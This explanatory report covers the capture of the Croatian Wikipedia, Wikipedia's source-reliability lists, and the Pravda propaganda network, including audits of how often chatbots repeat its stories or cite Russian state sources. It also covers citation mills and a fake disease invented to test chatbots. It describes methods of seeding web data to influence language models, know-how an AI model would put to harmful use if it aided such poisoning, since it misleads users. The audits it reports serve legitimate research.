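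From about 2011 to 2020, a small group controlled the Croatian Wikipedia and filled it with far-right accounts of history. In June 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation published an assessment by an outside expert, whom it kept anonymous. The group apparently consisted of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", according to a passage quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. The expert called the result "project capture", by analogy with the capture of a state by private interests.

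#### How the group bent the rules on sources

Wikipedia requires its articles to rest on reliable published sources and to represent them fairly. The group kept using footnotes but changed the sources they cited. The clearest example is its treatment of Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustasha, the Croatian fascist movement that governed a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp, but between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp", as translated in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023).

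The Jasenovac article gave historians' estimates of the number of victims the same weight as much lower ones from known denialists. A 2019 opinion piece in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, puts the number at 80,000 to 100,000, citing the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and the camp's memorial. It also cites a report about a denialist who reduced the number to several thousand. *The shame of Croatian Wikipedia*, a summary of Croatian reporting in the Serbian tabloid Telegraf, adds that the article's first reference was an interview with Igor Vukić, whose book presenting Jasenovac as a work camp was also listed as a source.

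An article like this can look well sourced because it cites a real book and a real newspaper, and giving two estimates side by side resembles the balance that Wikipedia asks for. To see the problem from the article alone, a reader would have to know which authors historians take seriously. Comparing it with other language editions would also have shown that something was wrong, but people seldom look up the same subject in four languages.

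The administrators could also stop other editors from repairing an article. One added a passage to the entry on Milan Tepić, a Yugoslav army officer, that called his final action "terrorist" and "lunatic". Other editors tried and failed to remove the passage, which was still there more than a year later. When an editor filed a formal complaint against two administrators, one of them deleted the complaint and blocked the editor indefinitely.

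Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people, including editors from the Croatian and Serbian editions and volunteers who work across many editions. Interviewees described an administrator who cited the rule against hate speech to block someone for mentioning the Croatian edition's far-right bias. Others used small faults of language or style as grounds to delete material on gay rights. One interviewee complained of "admins who behave like medieval lords". The group coordinated in private chats and rigged elections for administrators with sockpuppets, which are accounts one person runs while posing as several people. It also installed allies as checkusers, the volunteers who can see technical data about accounts and would normally catch sockpuppets. One of these checkusers later fabricated data to protect himself.

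#### Why help came late and what ended the capture

Editors had complained about the problem since about 2007, and the Croatian press had reported on the edition since 2010, according to *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021). In September 2013, Croatia's education minister told children not to use it because its content was falsified. That month Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, expressed interest in the allegations, but nothing substantial changed.

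Newspapers could sometimes get a single claim removed, but the administrators kept their positions. In March 2018 a columnist asked how the Croatian Wikipedia could attribute Hitler's invasion of Poland to a genocide of Germans, and two days later a news site reported that the claim was gone. In September, Milekić (2018), in *Croatian-language Wikipedia*, still described the edition as an incubator of right-wing radicalism.

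The main obstacle was the autonomy that works well for most editions. Wikipedia editors usually vote out a bad administrator, but here the administrators had blocked the other editors or driven them away. As late as June 2021, the edition's page on administrators described no process for removing one. The next step was a public discussion on Meta-Wiki, where volunteers from all editions settle common business, and editors opened one about the Croatian edition in 2013. The Foundation's expert wrote of the "evident failure" of this procedure and found no adequate alternative. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, admitted to Smallbones that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks". Eissfeldt meant in particular the risk of dividing speakers of closely related languages among separate editions, which left each with fewer editors and points of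 view.

The capture ended after another discussion on Meta-Wiki, where volunteers gathered evidence against the group's leader, who edited as Kubura. One volunteer said he had an "army of socks" (sockpuppet accounts). As a result of the discussion, Kubura was banned from all Wikimedia projects in November 2020. Other administrators lost their positions, and editors who had left began to return.

The Record reports that the Foundation banned the administrator after an investigation. Smallbones's dates make that unlikely, because the expert began work in February 2021, three months after the ban. Volunteers had already ended the capture, using a procedure that had failed for years, but the Foundation's assessment explained it and may help with future cases. The expert warned that the banned administrators might return under new names and recommended choosing administrators jointly with the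 neighbouring editions, or even reuniting all the editions.

#### Why it happened there

Kharazian and colleagues compared the Croatian edition with the Serbian edition because the two had similar histories, software and readerships and were open to the same nationalist arguments. They concluded that the Croatian edition was captured because it combined three things: it was worth capturing, its early leaders admitted few newcomers to positions of power, and it relied on personal relationships where the Serbian edition had written rules. In the Serbian edition's early days, anyone who edited for a month could become an administrator. This produced a leadership with mixed politics, which no faction could easily dominate. Later rules required voters in administrator elections to have had an account for at least three months, which made sockpuppets less useful.

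The Serbian edition now looks a weaker example of resistance than it did in 2023. On 30 March 2026 the Foundation banned at least six Serbian Wikipedia editors, including administrators, from all its projects. It gave no public reasons, but Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026), in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*, connect the bans with reports of nationalist and pro-government bias. An experienced editor told them that the six included both supporters and opponents of the Serbian government and didn't seem to be a coordinated group. If that is right, the case differs from what happened on the Croatian Wikipedia. The study also rested on one captured edition, and The Signpost (2024) notes that none of the study's authors spoke the language fluently.

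### How Wikipedia judges sources

The English Wikipedia's best-known tool is its perennial sources list, which records editors' decisions about publications they have repeatedly argued over. It has five categories: generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, deprecated and blacklisted. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023) explains the last two. Editors deprecate a source when they agree that nobody should normally cite it, although they may still cite it as evidence of what it has said about itself. They blacklist a site after persistent abuse, usually because somebody has kept adding links to it. Wikipedia's software then automatically refuses edits that add a link to the site, whereas enforcing a deprecation depends much more on editors noticing citations.

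*Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) counted the domains in each category in March 2023:

| Category | Domains |
|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 184 |
| No consensus | 137 |
| Generally unreliable | 178 |
| Deprecated | 125 |
| Blacklisted | 569 |

The list appears to have improved the English edition's references, according to earlier research cited in *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues, 2023). But its reach is limited. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 12.7% of the English edition's citations went to generally reliable sources, 2.9% to generally unreliable ones and 0.04% to blacklisted ones. Most of the rest probably went to sites the list doesn't cover. About one article in five cited at least one generally unreliable source, so editors evidently don't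 enforce the list strictly.

The list also rates publications as a whole. It could exclude a site like EP Today once editors had discussed it, but it would not flag a planted article on a hacked newspaper's site. It cannot protect a Wikipedia edition whose administrators decide which sources count.

#### The smaller editions

In May 2023 only 12 editions had such a list, and editors were maintaining six of them. The Persian list contained 14 sources and the French one gave no explicit reliability labels. Baigutanova and colleagues compared the other four:

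| Edition | Domains on its own list | Articles citing a domain on that list |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,156 | 22.9% |
| Chinese | 211 | 10.0% |
| Russian | 60 | 5.7% |
| Swedish | 51 | 0.8% |

Editors of other Wikipedias, such as the Uzbek or Armenian, can consult the English list but don't have to adopt its judgements. The *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid that the English edition has deprecated, appeared as a source in 181 editions. The Russian news site lenta.ru, which English editors have blacklisted, was a common source in the Russian and Armenian editions. Some of these differences are reasonable, because editors in London or Chicago may know little about a newspaper in Yerevan. Others could let propaganda in. European Security's *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles* describes a pilot study of four outlets, including NewsFront and SouthFront,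 that Wikipedia articles cited. Such a citation gives the outlet some of Wikipedia's standing, even if the editor who added it meant no harm.

Bad references may also spread by translation. Baigutanova and colleagues found that when an English article cited a deprecated or blacklisted source, versions of the article in other languages were especially likely to cite it too. Of the articles with such a source, 73% in Uzbek and 58% in Hebrew had started as translations, compared with less than 5% in large editions such as German and Japanese. These figures are only suggestive, because they don't show what share of all Uzbek articles are translations. If that share is also about 73%, translated articles are no more likely than others to cite such sources. Baigutanova and colleagues add that many language models and search engines build on Wikipedia, but they did not measure whether its weaker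 references affect those systems.

Poor material can also pass from other language editions into the English Wikipedia. In March 2026 the English Wikipedia banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, partly to keep out invented references. It made an exception for translating articles from other editions into English, if editors follow its guidance on checking the result. One editor who commented on Bluerasberry and colleagues' report had already found very poor English articles that turned out to be translations from the Serbian edition.

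All these tools depend on having enough people to use them. The Croatian edition averaged 181 active editors a month, and readers reached it from about four million devices. A few determined people can outvote or exhaust so few editors, with far less effort than it takes to build an audience of millions. Even the English edition fell to a record low of 411 active administrators in April 2026. The Serbian edition had ten for more than 704,000 articles.

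If an edition can't remove a bad administrator itself, the only remedies come from outside and work slowly. Editors have described similar abuses on the Azerbaijani Wikipedia, including private coordination, sockpuppets and revisionism about the Armenian genocide. Their complaint on Meta-Wiki closed in July 2019 with the removal of one administrator. In 2021 the Foundation banned several administrators of the Chinese edition over fears of infiltration. It treats such bans as a last resort and normally keeps its reasons private. After the Serbian bans, three more administrators gave up their powers, and editors signed an open letter of protest. Wikipedia's edit records are public, so the remaining editors can still examine everything the banned editors changed, but without the Foundation's reasons they don't know what to look for.

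## The Pravda network and the dispute over its effect on chatbots

Some of Wikipedia's weakest references lead to the Pravda network, whose sites republish Russian propaganda in many languages. Several Russian news outlets also use the name *Pravda*, which means "truth", but DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) reports that they have no connection with the network. Since early 2025 researchers have disagreed about how much the network affects what chatbots tell people. They suspect it of LLM grooming, which means publishing large amounts of text so that language models learn or retrieve it.

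### Millions of articles and few readers

*Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French government agency that investigates foreign interference online, exposed the network and identified 193 sites. The oldest 147, created from 2013 onwards, carried mostly harmless local news under the names of Russian and Ukrainian towns. In 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the operators added 41 sites for Russian speakers in Ukrainian towns. In 2023 they added five for Western readers, with "pravda" in their addresses. Some researchers use the name Pravda only for these five and their successors, and others use it for the whole network.

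Software produces all of the sites' content by copying posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, stories from Russian news agencies and notices from local institutions, and translating them where necessary. One French article translated the name of Catherine Colonna, the French foreign minister, as "The Column". In less than three months of 2023, the five newer sites published 152,464 articles. In November they averaged about 31,000 visits each, or roughly three visits per new article if the sites kept publishing at the same rate.

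According to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *French security agency reveals Russian propaganda network* (2024), VIGINUM found that TigerWeb, a web development company in Crimea, was central to creating and running the sites. VIGINUM also found that the sites shared technical features with Inforos, a network that the United States believes Russian military intelligence controls.

Output has grown since then. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted the articles that ten of the network's 97 sites published in 48 hours. The sites averaged 213 each, which would mean a little over 20,000 articles in two days across all 97 sites, or more than 3.6 million a year. This estimate is rough. One Serbian-language site published more than half of the articles in the sample, and without it the total would fall to about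 two million a year. But the sample also left out the site aimed at the United States, which published more in 48 hours than the ten sampled sites combined. Pulse Z cites a later count by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) of up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025. Many are translations of one another, so the number of different stories must be much smaller.

The American Sunlight Project inferred that the sites were intended for machines because they had no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. These flaws would annoy human readers but wouldn't affect a crawler. The group also considered two other explanations. The operators may simply have wanted to spread their material as widely as possible, or they may have hoped that people who saw a claim on several sites would start to believe it.

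The inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. The operators were already running sites like these in 2013, nine years before ChatGPT, so they didn't invent the method for language models. Poor formatting is also to be expected of cheap automated sites that nobody maintains. And the network has a more ordinary use, carrying material from sanctioned outlets such as the broadcaster RT at addresses the sanctions don't cover.

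The closest thing to a statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow whose fake local newspapers carried Storm-1516's stories. According to The Decoder, he told a conference there that the more diverse information is, "the more it influences the training and the future AI". But his view is weak evidence of what the people who built the Pravda network intended.

### The network's links on Wikipedia

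VIGINUM found an early case on the French Wikipedia. On 22 December 2023 somebody created an article about a military operation in the Red Sea, and the next day a user added two references to the French Pravda site. Both cited pages were copied from pro-Russian Telegram channels.

DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports a systematic search, conducted with the Finnish company CheckFirst, that found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 language editions. The Russian edition had 922 links and the Ukrainian 580, together 79% of the total. The English edition had 133, the French 28 and the German 19. Editors had added such links much faster since the invasion of Ukraine, and the investigators saw a strategy to shape the historical record while events were unfolding.

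Most of the editors who added the links probably took the sites for ordinary local news. The most-linked site was crimea-news.com, which belongs to the older, relatively apolitical set, and other old sites about Ukrainian towns were also common. Many of the pages containing the links were biographies or chronologies of the war. Those on the Ukrainian Wikipedia included accounts of Russian military losses, which a Kremlin propagandist would be unlikely to publicise. The editors still gave the network respectable links, but the links are weak evidence of an organised effort.

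The same investigation found 153 links to the network in Community Notes, the corrections that users of X attach to misleading posts. Most of these notes cited the sites to debunk them. A count of links alone doesn't show whether a note relies on a site or debunks it, and counts of chatbots' citations have the same weakness.

### The first audits of chatbots

The alarm about chatbots began with an audit, in which researchers put a fixed set of questions to several products and classify the answers. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported NewsGuard's audit of ten leading chatbots, which used 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according to The Decoder. These percentages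 fit a total of 450 answers, which would mean each chatbot was asked three questions per story, as in NewsGuard's 2024 test of Storm-1516's stories.

Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles directly, Nukta reports. Some did so while answering correctly. The Daily Declaration (2025) describes one that was asked whether Donald Trump had ordered the closure of an American base in the Greek city of Alexandroupolis. The chatbot correctly answered that he had not, but it linked to three Pravda articles claiming he had.

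The Pravda network publishes nothing original, so the headline figure of 33% does not measure the network's effect. A chatbot that repeats one of its stories may have found the story on RT, Telegram or another source the network copies. Only answers that cite the network directly can be traced to it.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, made further criticisms of NewsGuard's work. NewsGuard had not published all its questions, some of them were obscure and designed to get past safety filters, and by their account it had mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged the claim as disinformation. In April 2025 they ran their own audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot 13 questions in English, in four separate runs from each of two cities, Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers.

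Only 21 of the answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Thirty-four, or 8%, linked to a Pravda site, and four of those used the link to support a falsehood. About two-thirds of the other 30 said that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation, while the rest presented the Pravda site as one of the sources of "conflicting reports". Only one of the 30 warned that the site itself was a source of disinformation.

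The questions that produced these links are the main evidence in the dispute over grooming. Five came from NewsGuard and produced 14 of the links. Five others closely followed specific Pravda stories, such as one about biological laboratories in Armenia, and produced the other 20. Three questions about broad, widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming would have produced links in answers to all kinds of questions. They concluded that the links resulted from data voids, topics on which reliable sources are scarce.

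That conclusion rests on limited evidence, even though the study collected 416 answers. Almost all the links came from Copilot, which gave 104 of the answers. Its results were mostly similar across repeated runs, so the comparison largely shows how one product handled 13 questions, only three of them broad. The researchers call the study preliminary.

ISD published a third audit, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), in October 2025. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on five topics related to the war in Ukraine. Each topic had a neutral question, a biased one that assumed the Russian view, and a "malicious" one that demanded material to support that view. The questions were translated into five languages, which resulted in 300 answers.

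Almost 18% of the answers cited a source that ISD attributed to the Russian state, whether its ties were open or concealed. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. Only two links in the set led to the Pravda network, but some Russian material arrived by other indirect routes. When asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited an English RT article that an obscure Azerbaijani site had reposted, so a filter that blocked only RT's own address would have missed it.

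Citing Russian media in answer to a malicious question isn't always a mistake. Anyone who asks for details of how NATO is using Ukraine to change the regime in Moscow is asking for a Russian claim, and Russian media are an obvious place to find it. ISD did not count how many answers presented the cited claims as true.

The audit by NPR and NewsGuard in July 2026 added an ordinary web search as a comparison. The researchers wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran, and put all 30 questions to six chatbots. About three-quarters of the chatbots' answers debunked the story, meaning that they challenged it at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. A search counted as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. By that standard, the search engines failed more often than the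 chatbots but less often than the AI summaries shown above search results. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of those for which they appeared.

Some of the failures were partial. Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI added in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it couldn't find official confirmation. Readers who got that far would have had some reason for doubt, but *Le Point*'s name would already have made the story seem more credible.

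The result may slightly overstate how well the chatbots perform, because NewsGuard had fact-checked every story and chatbots that search the web may have found the corrections. Google objected that the questions were rare. That objection is partly fair, since a test made up entirely of false stories can't measure how often ordinary users come across one.

### The Latvian election audit

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) is the largest of the five audits and the only one to use questions in Russian. It examined what four AI assistants told people about the parliamentary election of 3 October 2026 in Latvia, which has a large Russian-speaking minority. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, a research body that NATO accredits but does not command, published the audit.

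The researchers wrote 54 questions about voting procedures, parties, candidates, history, minority rights and security. Over ten weeks before and after the vote, they asked Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews each question in Latvian, Russian and English. They collected 18,263 answers, or about 28 from each assistant per question in each language.

They then checked whether each answer cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), an account on an Estonian blog, gives the results for both the broad measure and a stricter one that counts only state-owned sources:

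| Language of the question | Owned or influenced by a hostile state | Owned by a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

The broad measure depends on the researchers' judgement about influence. The source the assistants cited most was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet that operates in Latvia and, in the researchers' assessment, follows Kremlin narratives. Someone who considers bb.lv a legitimate local outlet would prefer the stricter measure. The stricter measure halves the Russian rate, but that rate is then about 13 times the Latvian one instead of nine.

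Repeated answers to the same question tend to be similar, so the 18,263 answers are not all independent evidence. The Russian answers used hostile sources more often than the Latvian ones on 52 of the 54 questions, which is better evidence that the pattern is real than the total number of answers.

The assistants also differed greatly. In Russian, Gemini cited hostile sources in 57.5% of its answers, Claude in 41.4%, Google's AI Overviews in 20% and OpenAI's search service in 16.8%. For state-owned sources alone, the highest rate was nearly ten times the lowest. All four could draw on much the same web, so much of the difference must come from how the companies search it and choose among the results. Shortly before the election, Claude almost completely stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti, two Russian state outlets. Propastop suggests that Claude's search system or filter may have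 changed.

The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the hostile citations. Russia's foreign ministry, Sputnik, state foundations and other institutions that operate openly supplied far more. They were cited without the disguise of a cloned newspaper or an invented institute, and anyone who opens a page on the foreign ministry's site can see who runs it. But many users never open the link, and only 5.4% of the answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified them as such.

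Most of the answers to factual questions were accurate. Claude, for instance, used material from Russia's Central Election Commission to explain how Latvians elect their parliament, although official Latvian sources provide the same information. The harm is slight and comes mainly from presenting the commission as a natural authority on Latvian elections.

The choice of source matters more when no simple fact can settle the question. Hostile sources appeared most often in answers about history, language policy and minority rights. The share was as high as 80% on the question of whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers. A fair answer might well report the Russian government's view, but readers would need to know whose view it was.

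Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found no increase in hostile citations as the vote approached, which an organised campaign to influence the election might have produced. They also compared the results with 13,476 answers about Sweden's election the same year. In the Swedish study, 20.9% of answers in Russian cited sources linked to hostile states, compared with 0.1% of those in Swedish and less than 1% of those in Arabic or Somali.

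The study doesn't show whether any of this changed a vote, how many Latvians asked an assistant such questions in Russian, or what they would have read if they had used a search engine instead.

### Why the results differ

The audits produced figures from 4% to almost 35%, but they were counting different things:

| Audit | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Repeated a false story | 33.5% |
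| Alyukov and colleagues | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Linked to a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | Cited a source tied to the Russian state | 18% |
| NPR, chatbots only | Did not fully debunk a false story | About 25% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, Russian | Cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced | 34.6% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, Latvian | The same | 4.0% |

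Although the two highest figures are nearly equal, the Latvian audit does not confirm NewsGuard's, because it counted citations in mostly accurate answers, while NewsGuard counted falsehoods.

The wording of the questions also has a large effect. ISD's rate more than doubled from neutral to malicious questions on the same topics. Tests that start from an adversary's own stories, like the Demos study of the Foundation to Battle Injustice, show how a chatbot responds when a user brings it a false story. The Latvian researchers mostly asked things a voter might want to know.

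Language seemed to make little difference in ISD's tests, which found Russian state sources in 12 of 60 answers in Spanish and Italian and in nine of 60 in French and German. But ISD tested only five languages, all Western European, so it could not have found the effect that dominates the Latvian results. The problem also seems to extend beyond Russian. In 2026, NewsGuard asked in Mandarin how many people had signed a petition to impeach Taiwan's president, and DeepSeek cited Sputnik's Mandarin site for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. ChatGPT, asked about the petition in English, warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. This comparison is only an illustration, because the chatbots differed as well as the languages. NPR also cites a study in *Nature* that compared models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and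 found that the Chinese answers described China's government more favourably.

A ranking of chatbots from one audit is also a poor guide to the next. Gemini cited the fewest Russian state sources in ISD's audit and did best of the five chatbots in Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), a small test with four questions. A year later, it did worst when tested in Russian on the Latvian election. The products keep changing, which may explain the reversal, but so may the different questions and languages.

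### Grooming, data voids and retrieval bias

Researchers have offered three explanations for why chatbots cite these sources. One is deliberate grooming by the Pravda network or others like it. Another is data voids, which are topics that few reliable sources cover. The third is retrieval bias, a search system's tendency to favour some sources over others even when nobody has manipulated it.

The audits give little support to the idea that grooming has changed what chatbots retrieve. If it had, links to the Pravda network ought to be common. Seven of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested in early 2025 cited the network, but ISD found only two links in 300 answers that autumn, and a year later the network accounted for 1% of hostile citations in Latvia. The early reports may have exaggerated the problem, or the companies may have read them and blocked the sites, in which case the network could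 have had some effect before then. The audits don't show which explanation is right.

Data voids explain some of the failures well. The pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found fits this explanation, as does a working paper, mentioned by NPR, in which AI tools were less accurate when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that two models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers on contested topics with little mainstream coverage. Breaking news can also create a data void. On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video linked to Russia accused a Senate candidate of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims.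 At first, there was probably little other coverage for them to find.

Grooming and data voids are also less distinct than the dispute suggests. A data void is an opening that somebody may be trying to use for grooming. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the Pravda network can't be aiming at voids, because it republishes everything, including stories that Western media cover heavily. But a network that republishes everything will fill many voids without aiming at them. In 2023 VIGINUM found that the network's French site did not appear among Google's first results for broad searches such as "France Ukraine", but ranked first for some narrow searches about current events.

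The Latvian results are harder to explain by data voids. Hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where the assistants had plenty of reliable material. If a shortage of reliable sources were the main cause, hostile sources should have appeared least often on those topics.

The data-void account could still hold if topics that are well documented in Latvian are thinly covered in Russian. The researchers' advice that public authorities make reliable information available in different languages gives this some support. Arabic and Somali speakers in Sweden presumably face a similar shortage, yet fewer than 1% of the answers in their languages cited hostile sources. The difference may arise because a void helps an adversary only once someone fills it, and Russia publishes an enormous amount in Russian about its neighbours. A direct test would check, for each question, whether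 a search in Russian turned up good sources that the assistant did not use.

Retrieval bias fits the Latvian evidence best, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues favour this explanation. An assistant asked a question in Russian probably searches in Russian and finds what Russian institutions have published for human readers over many years. This would account for the effect of language, the steady rate before the election and the prominence of official sites. NPR found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as ordinary search results linked to them, so some of the bias may come from the search engine.

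Russia shares responsibility for the effects of retrieval bias. The state spent decades building media for Russian speakers abroad, and the assistants now repeat material from those outlets, often without naming the source. But the remedy is different from the one for a covert network. Blocking every Pravda site would have removed 1% of the hostile citations in Latvia, and much of the rest came from institutions whose names and owners are public.

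All of this concerns retrieval, and the effect on pretraining is still largely unknown. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for the network's main English-language site in Common Crawl's archive. The archive held 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny fraction of an archive that adds roughly two billion pages in each monthly release, and developers filter the pages before training on them.

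The investigators wanted to test whether a model had memorised any Pravda articles by giving it the opening of one and seeing whether it could complete the rest. This method recovered an RT article almost word for word. But it works best on large models that have not yet been trained for conversation, and developers release few of those. The one the investigators used, from Meta, was trained on nothing published after December 2023, and most of the network's articles are newer than that.

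## Fake papers and bought citations

A scientific paper has much more standing than a page on a Pravda site, which has almost none of its own, because readers assume that other experts checked the paper before a journal published it. Citation counts also give every paper and author a public score. People can fake papers and buy citations. Most known customers seem to want jobs and promotions rather than political influence, but at least one seller was willing to serve a fictitious customer.

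### How scholars keep score

A work gains a citation when a later paper lists it among its references. Databases count these citations for each paper and each author. The best-known summary of an author's record is the h-index, the largest number h such that h of the author's papers have at least h citations each.

Suppose a scientist has five papers with 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations. The h-index is 4, because four of the papers have at least four citations each but not all five have at least five. One more citation for the fourth paper and two for the fifth would raise it to 5. A hundred more for the most-cited paper would leave it at 4, so a few citations to the right papers can raise the h-index more than a large number to others.

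The score also depends on which documents a database includes and counts. Scopus, a subscription database, covers journals selected by an advisory board. Google Scholar, which is free, includes almost anything online that looks like a paper, even preprints, which authors post without review by other experts. This makes Google Scholar good for finding new work, but it also lets anyone who can post a document add to somebody's citation count.

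### The scientist who did not exist

In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) first surveyed academics at ten leading universities about whether they rely on citation counts. Most respondents said they considered citations when judging candidates for jobs or promotion, and over 60% of that group got the figures mainly from Google Scholar. These percentages are a rough guide, because only 574 people answered, fewer than 2% of the more than 30,000 emailed.

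The team then invented a scientist interested in "fake news" and affiliated them with an invented university. ChatGPT wrote 20 papers for this author, and the team posted them on three preprint servers. The papers cited only the author's own work. Google Scholar credited the author with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, and ranked them 36th among the most-cited researchers on fake news.

Twenty worthless papers can produce such numbers if each one cites the other 19. That makes 20 × 19 = 380 citations, and because every paper has 19 of them, the h-index is 19. The team's actual pattern was a little messier, since some references were to papers that nobody had written. Google Scholar listed those papers too, and counted their citations. One server deleted the author's account and papers after two weeks, but the citations from them stayed in Google Scholar.

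A careful hiring committee could have caught this by opening a few of the papers and seeing that the author cited only themselves. Bought citations appear in other people's papers. While examining suspicious profiles, Ibrahim and colleagues found a company that sold citations and paid it $300 for 50. They gave it ten of the invented author's papers to be cited. Within 40 days, five new papers by other people had provided the 50 citations.

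Four of the five papers appeared in the same special issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry, although they discussed politics and fake news. In two of the five, the text mentioned none of the works in the reference list. In the other three, between 69% and 90% of the listed works never came up in the text. Anyone reading the papers would have noticed this, but a database counts a reference whether or not the text uses it.

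Switching to Scopus would remove much of the padding. The team examined five real authors with highly irregular profiles and found that 96% of the citations Google Scholar gave them in their best year were missing from Scopus. For similar authors with normal profiles, the figure was 43%. But the seller advertised 22 peer-reviewed journals and claimed that Scopus covered 14 of them. If that was true, some bought citations would still appear in Scopus.

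Ibrahim and colleagues also proposed a warning sign, the c²-index, which is the largest number n such that n papers each cite an author at least n times. Most scientists score 1, while the five irregular authors scored between 23 and 45. Some Nobel laureates also score above 40, because other scientists often cite many of their papers together. The team therefore multiplied the index by the share of an author's citations that arrive in bulk. No Nobel laureate scored above 2 on the adjusted version, while four scientists from known publishing scandals all scored above 5.

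This catches people who buy many citations more easily than people who buy few. Suppose a scientist with 500 genuine citations, none of them in bulk, buys 50 more from five papers. The c²-index is 5 and the bulk share is 50/550, or about 9%, so the adjusted score is only 0.45.

*Scientific Reports* published the study in 2025 as *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers*. That May, Richardson (2025) complained in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* that Google Scholar still appeared to have done nothing. Fifteen years earlier, a fictitious researcher called Ike Antkare had become one of the world's most-cited scientists. A cat named Larry had also accumulated many citations.

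Real researchers have benefited too. Retraction Watch's *How to juice your Google Scholar h-index, preprint by preprint* (2025) describes a postdoctoral researcher whose citations rose from around 100 in 2023 to 629 in 2024. The researcher had uploaded ten short documents to a preprint server in two days, all full of self-citations. The researcher's Google Scholar profile has since disappeared.

It is often harder to tell who is responsible. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, checked who had cited her work and found a fake article that turned out to be part of a network. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* reports that the network used language models to rephrase genuine research. The researchers who gained most from the citations denied any involvement and said they had reported the articles themselves, according to Retraction Watch's *A citation alert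 led researchers to a network of fake articles*. They may be telling the truth, because anyone can cite anyone. A database that automatically punished the beneficiaries would let people frame their rivals.

Databases count some citations that never appear in the citing paper. Retraction Watch's *How thousands of invisible citations sneak into papers* (2023) covers a study of these citations. One author gained 1,564 this way and one journal gained 826. Reading the citing papers would expose most of the tricks above, but it would reveal these citations only to someone who also compared each paper with its database record.

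All these cases involve deceiving academics and databases. Experiments on language models are needed to find out whether they respond in similar ways, for example by giving more weight to some journals than others.

### A disease invented for chatbots

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show her students how material on the web reaches language models. The condition supposedly turned people's eyelids pink after long exposure to blue light from screens. Her team posted two blog posts and two preprints about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on reporting in *Nature*.

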